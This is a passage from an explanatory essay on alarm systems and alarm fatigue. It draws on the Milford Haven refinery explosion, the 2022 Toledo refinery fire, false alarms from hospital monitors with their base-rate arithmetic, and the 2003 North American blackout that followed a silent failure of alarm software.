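The staff could have interrupted this by shutting the cracker down. HSE lists their attempts to keep it running among the day's failures, but the need to stop was less obvious to them than it is in the report, because the valve read as open and they had no mass balance.

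### 275 alarms in under eleven minutes

According to the full report, the control system had about 2,040 configured alarms, 87 percent of them high priority. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms:

275 / 10.7 × 10 = 257 alarms per ten minutes

257 / 2 = about 128 alarms per operator per ten minutes

That is nearly 13 times the usual threshold for a flood, or one alarm per operator every 4.7 seconds. These figures hold only if the two operators could divide the alarms evenly without reading each other's. Peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing alarm systems, according to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, so the refinery was probably not unusual.

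*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) cites an estimate that an operator needs about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm during an upset. Researchers derived the estimate from video of operators in realistic simulator training. At that pace, two operators could have dealt with 26 of the 275 alarms.

The most important alarm sounded earlier, at 12:56 p.m., nearly half an hour before the explosion. It was a critical alarm for a high level in the flare drum, and nobody is known to have seen it. The count of 275 alarms covers a later period, so it doesn't measure how busy the operators were at 12:56. But with 87 percent of the alarms marked high priority, the label would have done little to make this one stand out.

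The total number of alarms is unknown. The control system stored alarms in journals that held only 500 records each, then overwrote the oldest. Four of the 16 journals relevant to the accident had been overwritten by the time investigators wanted them, and the count of 275 comes from a single surviving journal. At the rate recorded in that journal, a journal would fill up in less than 20 minutes. An explosion can set off many more alarms, so such a journal is likely to lose the record of what led up to an accident.

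Limited storage no longer justifies an incomplete alarm journal. At 200 bytes a record, a million alarms take up 200 megabytes. A refinery can size its journals for the worst alarm flood it expects and copy them continuously to another machine. Even a complete journal can show that an alarm sounded at 12:56 p.m., but not that anyone read it. Uber's inward-facing camera was a flawed safeguard, but it did record where the safety driver was looking.

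### Deciding what deserves an alarm

In its 1997 report, HSE asked companies to make safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and to limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a 1998 research report for HSE found that the Texaco problems were widespread in industry.

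Three documents set out how companies should manage alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), covers unoccupied and remote control rooms as well as staffed ones. ISA, the society behind the American standard, published ISA-18.2 in 2009. The ISA-18.2 committee led the work on an international version, IEC 62682, which ISA then used as the starting point for its 2016 revision of the American standard. The current edition of IEC 62682 is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

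The method starts with a written alarm philosophy, in which a company defines what an alarm is, how to rank alarms and who is responsible for them. A team of experts from several disciplines then reviews the alarms one at a time, a process called rationalisation. For each alarm, the team records what the operator should do, what happens if nobody does it and how much time there is to act. A message that requires no action is not an alarm. EEMUA 191 treats alerts, events and prompts as separate functions, so a note that a pump has started on schedule can go in a log without sounding a buzzer.

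A full review is expensive. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers, allows an existing plant to start by dealing with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If the figures remain poor or the priorities are badly distributed, the guidance calls for the full review.

### One flare-drum alarm

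Suppose a team is reviewing the high-level alarm on a flare drum like the one at Milford Haven. It easily qualifies as an alarm because an operator can respond by starting the fast pump-out, finding where the liquid is coming from and, if necessary, shutting the unit down. If nobody acts, liquid can enter a pipe that may not withstand it.

The time available is harder to work out. Suppose, using invented figures, that at the worst plausible inflow, liquid takes 30 minutes to rise from the alarm level to the outlet. The operator takes five minutes to notice and understand the alarm, a colleague takes ten to reach the drum and open a valve, and the pumps take five to catch up. The response therefore takes 20 minutes, which leaves a margin of ten. If the inflow could be twice as fast, the liquid would reach the outlet in 15 minutes, before the response was complete. The team could set the alarm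 at a lower level or recommend that the pumps start automatically, as they did at Milford Haven before 1991. HSE's rule about ultimate safety and Bainbridge's advice on failures that develop too fast for a person both support using automatic pumps.

*Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the usual grid for setting an alarm's priority, which combines the severity of the consequence with the maximum time available to respond. The drum alarm ranks high because the consequence is severe and operators have less than half an hour to respond. An alarm for a filter that will clog in two days ranks low. The standards suggest that about 80 percent of alarms should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. By that split, about 100 of Milford Haven's 2,040 alarms would be high priority, but nearly 1,800 were.

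Next the team stops the alarm from repeating. Liquid in a drum surges, so an alarm set at 60 percent full could sound dozens of times while the level hovers around 60. A deadband of five points prevents this by keeping the alarm from clearing, and so from sounding again, until the level drops to 55. A ten-second delay would also make the system ignore a brief splash. A delay leaves less time to respond, which matters little when the drum takes 30 minutes to fill but a great deal when it takes two. Neither setting helps much when a sensor gives a steady false reading, which is closer to the problem with hospital monitors.

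Operators can also shelve an alarm, which silences it until a time limit runs out, for instance while a technician repairs a faulty sensor. For the flare drum, the team might forbid shelving, or allow it only if a supervisor consents and someone checks the level by other means.

The last method is to suppress alarms according to the state of the plant. When a pump stops unexpectedly, the operator may get one alarm for the pump, another for low flow and a third for low pressure. The system can detect that the pump has stopped and suppress the other two. When a whole unit shuts down, it can suppress all the alarms except those that help the operator deal with the shutdown. The flare-drum alarm must stay active, because the relief system is most likely to send liquid to the drum during a shutdown.

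After all this, the plant measures whether its alarm system is working. The IChemE guidance gives these benchmarks for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
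| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | More than 20 |

For the third row, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

### Where the targets come from

The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on a judgement about how many alarms an operator can handle. The operator has to detect each alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, do it and check whether it worked. Chemical Engineering explains that a person can generally do this once every ten minutes, or about 150 times a day, without neglecting other duties. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* noted that the limits various organisations had suggested were typically not based on empirical research.

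The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and equipment suppliers, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to supply one. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes them. In the first, students ran a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. They spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At that rate a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue built up. The operators kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

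These results make the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes look conservative. David Strobhar, an engineer involved in the research, suggested in Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* that good operators with good displays might be able to handle 20 to 25. A journal paper on pipeline control rooms, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommended a lower limit of one alarm a minute.

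The lower limit seems wiser for a real upset. Participants in the experiments only handled alarms, whereas a refinery operator also adjusts the process and talks to people outside. That may be why the estimate from simulator training, 49 seconds per alarm, is about twice as long. No session in either experiment lasted more than an hour. The professionals also coped partly by letting low-priority alarms wait, which only works if most alarms are low priority. The rate per operator at Milford Haven was more than four times the highest in these two experiments, so these uncertainties don't change the verdict on the refinery.

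### How plants measure up

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target of averaging less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter averaged between one and two. But no console stayed below ten alarms in every ten-minute period. Two came close, possibly because nothing serious had gone wrong during the months measured. Twenty-four had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that the sample over-represented their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

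Those figures are more than 20 years old, but alarm floods have continued. In September 2022, a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reports in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* that board operators had faced a flood of 3,712 alarms over nearly 12 hours. That is about 52 every ten minutes, shared among the operators. The CSB found that the excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors.

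The accident resembled Milford Haven in other ways. After a morning leak forced one unit to shut down, a distillation tower became unstable. Its high-pressure alarm sounded continuously for about eight hours, so it could not alert operators if the pressure rose again. Managers met that afternoon and decided against shutting the tower down. One of them summarised the outcome in an email but never sent it. The night-shift coordinator told the CSB that he had "never seen it operate like that".

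Early in the night shift, a surge of naphtha, a light flammable liquid, began to fill the drum that collects condensed vapour from the top of the tower. The level rose from 65 to 89 percent in less than two minutes. The drum had a high alarm at 68 percent and a more urgent one at 70, so the two probably sounded within ten seconds of each other, and the first gave almost no extra time to act. To make room, an operator sent naphtha to a gas plant that was out of service. He did not know that the day shift had closed a valve there, which made the plant fill faster. The naphtha overflowed into the refinery's fuel gas system. Two workers outside, who may have thought they were draining a water-based solution, released it onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire.

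A monthly average can hide a day like this. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so even if one console had received all 3,712 alarms, they would have raised its average by less than one per ten minutes. Twelve hours is also only 1.7 percent of the month, a share that the IChemE table would not class as poor. Only the peak rate would clearly show the problem. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the CSB says it told the refinery to stop judging its alarms by a single monthly average and to analyse individual floods. The CSB says the refinery's current owner now reviews floods daily and monthly, and tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

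### What suppression can hide

Removing alarms does not always help. Stanton et al. reviewed published evidence in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and concluded that efforts to reduce alarms had succeeded less than people expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. In their own experiment, they varied the share of alarms that mattered between 2 and 10 percent and showed a new alarm every one, four or eight seconds. The speed affected how well people detected the important alarms, but the share did not. If the same is true in a control room, irrelevant alarms do harm mainly by arriving too fast, and a plant could sometimes slow them down or group them without hiding them.

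The experiment tested only detection. A real operator must also respond, and irrelevant alarms take time away from responding, however fast or slowly they arrive. Some suppression therefore seems unavoidable in a large plant, but it depends on the system correctly identifying the plant's state.

At Toledo, the operators treated the gas plant as "in bypass", although gas could still flow through it. A rule that suppressed high-level alarms in bypassed units would have hidden the overflow that night, though it would have seemed sensible because an idle vessel has no level to control. At Milford Haven, low flow out of the vessel was the sign of the stuck valve. A rule might have suppressed low-flow alarms after the storm, because low flow is also normal when a unit has lost its feed.

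Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring two independent measurements, such as a valve position and a flow, before a rule takes effect, and by cancelling the suppression when the two disagree. Shelved alarms need a visible list that the outgoing shift reviews with the incoming one, because an alarm that one operator silenced for a good reason looks like a healthy reading to the next. A failed alarm system looks the same, as power grid operators in Ohio discovered in 2003. The journal can still record suppressed alarms, so investigators can later find out what the operators were not shown.

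## Hospital monitors: false alarms

Most alarms on a hospital ward are false or require no action, and nurses learn to expect this. The alarms usually come more slowly than at Milford Haven, where they arrived faster than the operators could read them. Hospitals find it hard to remove alarms because almost any of them could occasionally mean that a patient is dying.

### From heartbeat to alarm

A bedside monitor continuously reads sensors on the patient. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, which the monitor draws as an electrocardiogram (ECG). A light sensor, usually on a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The monitor calculates numbers such as the heart rate from these signals and triggers an alarm if a number stays outside its limits for a few seconds. Separate software looks for abnormal rhythms by finding the spike that each heartbeat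 makes in the ECG. If it finds no spike for five or six seconds, it reports that the heart has stopped.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm at 77 beds in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes, which is well below the rate of an alarm flood in a refinery.

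Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the full recordings and judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient set off 45 percent of all the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The five electrodes gave seven views of the heart, called leads. This patient's spikes were small in six of them, but the software could have counted the heartbeats correctly from the seventh. In 91 percent of the false reports of a stopped heart that the researchers analysed, a spike was visible in at least one lead. Movement caused other errors; for example, brushing one's teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm.

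Many true alarms required no action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors gave 168 true alarms for it, 12 of them for episodes that lasted that long. The most common alarms, nearly 855,000 in the month, were for premature heartbeats. Manufacturers designed these alarms when doctors treated premature beats with drugs. The alarms remained after a trial published in 1989 linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo.

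Alarm limits that don't suit the patient cause additional alarms. One patient with a persistently irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135, and the default upper limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

An alarm can therefore be correct without being *actionable* (warranting attention or treatment). *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that 95 percent of heart-rate alarms in a children's intensive care unit were correct but only 1 percent were actionable. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) reported that the actionable share of all alarms ranged from under 1 percent to 36 percent across hospital settings.

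### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Better software would remove many false alarms, but the rarity of serious events would still cause a problem. Suppose a dangerous event is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks that a monitor makes. The monitor detects 99 percent of events and wrongly sounds an alarm on 2 percent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 events, and it detects 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

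99 / (99 + 1,998) = 0.047

Fewer than 5 percent of the alarms are real, although the monitor is right on 98 percent of its checks. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with an event (the base rate), *s* the share of events detected and *f* the share of other checks that set off an alarm:

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real, *f* has to fall to about the size of *p*, in this case from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

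A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is high for a life-threatening event. The 12 long episodes of ventricular tachycardia in San Francisco occurred over 48,173 hours of monitoring. At one check a minute, that is about one episode per 240,000 checks, and the detector in the example would give nearly 5,000 false alarms for each real one.

### Thresholds, delays and second signals

A designer can make the threshold stricter, but the monitor will then miss more events. If readings with and without an event follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that cuts the false-alarm rate in the example from 2 to 0.1 percent also cuts the detection rate from 99 to 90 percent.

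A short delay before an alarm sounds screens out brief abnormal readings, as it does in refineries. Welch, cited by Drew and colleagues, estimated that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could reduce alarms by 70 percent, but the monitor would then never report an event that ended within 15 seconds. In San Francisco, a ten-second delay would have removed 85 percent of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, leaving those that the hospital's heart-rhythm specialist wanted to know about. But all 12 episodes that lasted 30 seconds were cardiac arrests, so waiting that long would have been dangerous.

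The monitor could also require two signals to agree. If each has the accuracy in the example and their errors are independent, together they detect 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 percent of events and give false alarms on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of other checks. The results for 100,000 checks are:

| Design | Events missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1 | 1,998 | 5% |
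| Stricter threshold | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Delay that removes 70% of false alarms | 1, plus events that end too soon | 599 | 14% |
| Two signals, independent errors | 2 | 40 | 71% |
| Two signals, second repeats half the first's false alarms | 2 | 999 | 9% |

The last two rows show how much the value of a second signal depends on its independence from the first. In one San Francisco recording, movement produced a signal that looked like ventricular tachycardia. It also produced a reading of 162 breaths a minute, because the monitor measured breathing through the same electrodes. A pressure sensor in the patient's artery showed a normal pulse throughout and would have been a much better second signal.

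### How people respond

Alarm fatigue usually means that staff who hear many unimportant alarms become less sensitive to them and respond slowly or not at all. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still had no agreed definition. The term became prominent in the United States after press reports in 2010 about a hospital patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

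In the laboratory, people adjust to unreliable alarms quite precisely. For *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, such as a quarter when a quarter were true. The other 10 percent tended to answer all the alarms or none.

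When 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm makes the correct choice 75 percent of the time, but one who matches that rate by answering a random 75 percent of them is correct only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the time. With the monitor in the worked example, a person who matched and could not tell the alarms apart would answer fewer than 5 percent of them and ignore about 94 of the 99 real ones. However, Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that unreliable, and nurses can often tell a likely emergency from a loose electrode.

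Unreliable aids can also be worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites work by Wickens and Dixon that puts the threshold at about 75 percent reliability. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Reliability here means the share of the aid's judgements that are correct, including judgements that no alarm is needed. The monitor in the worked example scores 98 percent on this measure, well above the threshold, even though 95 percent of its alarms are false.

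Wickens and Colcombe also separate *compliance* (responding when an alarm sounds) from *reliance* (trusting that all is well when it doesn't). False alarms reduce compliance, and missed events reduce reliance. In their experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target while an alert system that was 75 percent reliable monitored for approaching aircraft. When the system gave four false alarms per miss rather than one, the pilots complied less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the main task. Some false alarms are therefore worth having. But about half the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, whereas the hospital detector in the example gives nearly 2,000 false alarms per miss.

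### Nurses on camera

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how long they took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. When no clinician was in the room, the median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer if the same patient had set off more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could workload or differences between patients, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

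The group's later, larger study did not find the same short-term effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that recent nonactionable alarms made no difference to response time, and that only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. They were also faster if the patient had previously had an alarm that needed treatment, and slower if family members were in the room.

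These differences look more like judgement than desensitisation to alarms. A nurse who knows that a parent is watching the child can reasonably finish another task first. But HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses with less than a year's experience responded in about half the time of more experienced nurses, and that response times rose by 15 percent with each hour of a shift. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to alarms that needed no action might affect response times more than exposure in the previous two hours. Experienced nurses may also be better at telling which alarms can wait.

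*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to high-severity alarms by one second, but fewer than five to slow the response to low-severity alarms by the same amount. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they trust, so it is important that the severity labels are right.

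When the alarms are bad enough, staff filter them themselves. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports that nurses in a children's unit ignored the monitors, moved the limits to extreme values or switched the alarms off. A hospital that keeps its default settings may therefore still end up with fewer working alarms, selected by the staff most tired of the noise.

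### Changing the defaults in Boston

Boston Medical Center's cardiology unit found that most "warning" alarms, which signalled potential problems such as a low heart rate, did not need a sound. WGBH's *Silencing many hospital alarms leads to better health care* (2014) reports that the hospital silenced these and upgraded others, such as the one for a pause in the heart rhythm, to "crisis" alarms, which require immediate action. The hospital also widened the default heart-rate limits and let nurses adjust settings for individual patients.

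Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from an average of 12,546 a day to 1,424, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms* reports that the hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes. Extending the new defaults to all 310 beds with remote heart monitoring cut audible alarms by 60 percent across the hospital, according to ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical device safety.

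The fall in noise is too large to be chance, but the evidence on safety is weaker. If each patient has a probability *r* of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which drops below 5 percent once *r* exceeds about 3/*n*. So if 500 patients pass through a unit unharmed, the true risk could still be as high as 3/500, or 1 in 167. Comparing two policies requires many more patients. Suppose 1 patient in 10,000 dies because of a missed alarm under the old settings. A trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that risk.

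Experts also disagree about which alarms should be audible. The Boston hospital made accelerated ventricular rhythm, an abnormal rhythm at a near-normal heart rate, a crisis alarm so that nurses would see each case as it happened. Drew and colleagues objected that patients tolerate this rhythm well and that guidelines advise against treating it. Their hospital made this alarm silent, expecting to avoid more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

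### What trials have found

Only two of the eight studies of alarm reduction in the 2016 systematic review were randomised experiments. In one, recovery-room monitors sounded when a patient's blood oxygen fell below either 90 or 85 percent. The 85 percent limit produced 61 percent fewer alarms, but 6 percent of the patients monitored at that limit had a genuine shortage of oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2 percent of the others. Staff presumably got fewer early warnings at the lower limit, and so had less chance to act before a shortage lasted that long. A before-and-after study that didn't measure oxygen would have shown the drop in alarms but missed the increase in oxygen shortages.

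The other randomised trial compared disposable ECG wires with reusable ones. The disposable wires produced 29 percent fewer alarms for lost signals, with no reported harm. This gain is smaller, but better wires can reduce false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive.

A third study, which had comparison wards but was not randomised, monitored the blood oxygen of every patient on a ward. The alarms had wide limits and delays, and there were only four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care also fell. Quiet settings can apparently accompany better care, although the patients may have benefited mainly from being monitored at all.

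Recent research has not filled the gap. A review by Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found that programmes combining several measures were associated with fewer nonactionable alarms. But new studies often have the same weaknesses as older ones. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025) reported good results with anaesthesia staff, but listed as limitations its single site, its before-and-after design and the continuing need for data on patient outcomes.

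### Filters and what they miss

Newer systems filter alerts before anyone hears them. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026), removing faulty readings reduced the median number of alerts per patient per day only from 74 to 67. Ignoring brief or mild deviations then reduced it to five. This fits the hospital finding that many alarms are correct but unimportant. The count alone cannot show whether any of the discarded alerts mattered.

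A second sensor can help software recognise movement. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) describes a portable ECG system that adds a motion sensor and cuts the false-positive rate from 14.0 to 4.7 percent. At about 100,000 heartbeats a day, that is still some 4,700 false alarms. A trained model, like a simple threshold, produces many false alarms when most heartbeats are normal. Requiring an abnormality to persist for five beats would bring the daily total below 500, according to the paper's estimate.

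Machine learning can also forecast a patient's measurements and sound an alarm based on the forecast. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using stored intensive care records, a neural network detected 84.6 percent of events and reduced the false-alarm rate by 38.4 percent compared with simple limits. In the worked example, the same performance would give 1,231 false alarms and 85 real ones, so only about 6 percent of alarms would be real. The paper recommends testing the system on live wards before anyone uses it, because the simulation left out how clinicians respond.

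Overall accuracy is a misleading target for such a model, because in the worked example a filter that suppressed every alarm would be right on 99.9 percent of checks. Developers would rather train on whether each alarm led to treatment, but *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) found no public dataset with that information. Even in such a dataset, an alarm that staff wrongly ignored would look like one that needed no action.

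A filter's mistakes are also harder to notice than a monitor's. Staff can complain about a false alarm, but when a filter suppresses a true one, the nurse hears nothing. A hospital can limit the danger by first running a new filter in the background and reviewing which alarms it would have silenced. It can also exempt alarms for lethal rhythms and turn others into silent messages that remain in the log. Drew and colleagues proposed letting the nurse decide whether to change an alarm limit. If a patient's heart rate averaged 135, the monitor would prompt the nurse to raise the limit or leave it alone, then offer to restore it once the rate came down.

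The monitors in San Francisco already had one useful safeguard. If interference disturbed the ECG for too long, they suspended all rhythm detection, even for lethal rhythms, and sounded a continuous tone like a foghorn. Without that tone, nurses could have assumed a patient was well when the monitor had stopped checking.

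## The 2003 North American blackout: an alarm system that failed silently

The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no equivalent of the heart monitors' foghorn tone. The software stopped working early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003 without alerting the operators, and for almost an hour and a half they took the lack of alarms as evidence that their part of the grid was healthy. Soon after 4 p.m. a blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

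### The afternoon of 14 August

Protective relays disconnect, or "trip", a power line when they detect a short circuit. The power then flows along the remaining lines, which heat up and sag. FirstEnergy's operators monitored the lines through an energy management system, software that collected and displayed readings from substations and sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a reading passed its limit.

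| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm and logging software stops |
| 2:20 to 2:25 | Some remote terminals in substations fail |
| 2:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects |
| 2:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 | The backup fails |
| 3:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips and stays out |
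| 3:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm software remains frozen |
| 3:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips and stays out |
| 3:39 | Lower-voltage lines begin to trip; 16 eventually fail |
| 3:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips for the last time |
| 3:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 4:05 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the cascade begins |

The three large lines that failed between 3:05 and 3:41 were all within their emergency ratings, but they tripped because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The Sammis–Star line tripped without touching anything, because its relays reacted to very high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. By 4:12, much of the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands.

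Several people phoned the control room with accurate information. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called at 2:32 about the line's trip five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own readings as a "fluke", although one of its technicians had verified the trip. When a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes at about 3:35, one FirstEnergy operator said "I'm not showing anything," and the operators began to suspect trouble on someone else's system.

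Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's IT staff to the failed terminals and to both server failures, but the staff did not tell the operators. After the restart at 3:08, they checked that all the expected processes were running and concluded that the repair had worked, without asking the operators whether alarms were arriving again. The company said that the IT staff first learned of the alarm failure when an operator called at 3:42.

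By then, repairing the alarms was risky because it required a "cold" restart, which shuts down every computer in the system. IT staff and operators discussed a restart but decided against it, because the grid already looked precarious and they would have had even less information until the restart finished. Staff restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

### The software fault

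The system was GE Energy's XA/21. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how engineers spent about eight weeks searching roughly a million lines of alarm-handling code before they found a race condition, a bug in which processes interfere with each other because of their timing. A coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

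As a simplified example, suppose a program stores alarms as a chain, in which each record gives the location of the next. Two processes add records at the same time, and each rewrites the links without allowing for the other's changes. Two records may then point to each other, so a program that follows the chain loops between them forever. Programmers normally prevent this with a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished.

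The fault could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and GE's engineers had to insert artificial delays to reproduce it. A GE manager said that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and he doubted that more testing would have helped. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for hospital patients, the failure rate could still have been as high as one per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system. If each ran one copy continuously, together they would run it for about 876,000 hours a year, and one failure per million hours would mean nearly one failure a year among them.

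The operators got no direct sign of the fault because the alarm program never crashed. It kept running without finishing the alarm it was working on, while new data piled up. When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup server still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The rest of the system went on collecting valid data and sending them to neighbouring companies.

The alarm failure left indirect signs. The Task Force found that while both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and no operator seems to have reported them. One operator's handwritten log mentions the loss of alarms at 2:14, but he may have added the entry later, and there is no evidence that he told anyone at the time.

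### Silence as evidence

A failed alarm system is silent, just like a working one in a healthy plant. Operators in most control rooms take silence to mean that all is well, but they cannot tell the two cases apart without some other sign that the alarms are working.

An unusually long silence can be a sign that an alarm system has failed. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute made a similar point to The Register: "If we see a system that's behaving abnormally well, we should probably be suspicious." If alarms arrive at irregular times but average one every ten minutes, the target for a refinery console, the chance of 50 minutes without one is e⁻⁵, or less than 1 percent. If they average one a day, 96 percent of hours are silent, so a quiet hour is almost no evidence of a failure. Removing unnecessary alarms can therefore let a dead alarm system go unnoticed for longer.

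It is less certain how much difference working alarms would have made. GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that blamed its software, because the operators still had access to accurate information. But they would have had to search many separate screens for it continually, and they had no reason to do so while they believed the alarms were working.

The grid was within its limits until 3:05. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand before 3:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 4:05 the operators would have had to cut 1,500 megawatts. An early warning would therefore have given them more time and left them with less demand to cut. However, FirstEnergy's operators knew from about 3:45 that they were in serious trouble and still didn't cut off any customers. They had no simulator training for emergencies. The regional coordinator's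 alarms were working, but its staff missed the signals of FirstEnergy's line trips.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, traced the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations and rejected the failed alarm processor as an explanation. One omission was that FirstEnergy had nothing to warn it that the alarms had stopped, even though the alarm software had failed before, according to what its staff told investigators.

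### Heartbeats, watchdogs and test alarms

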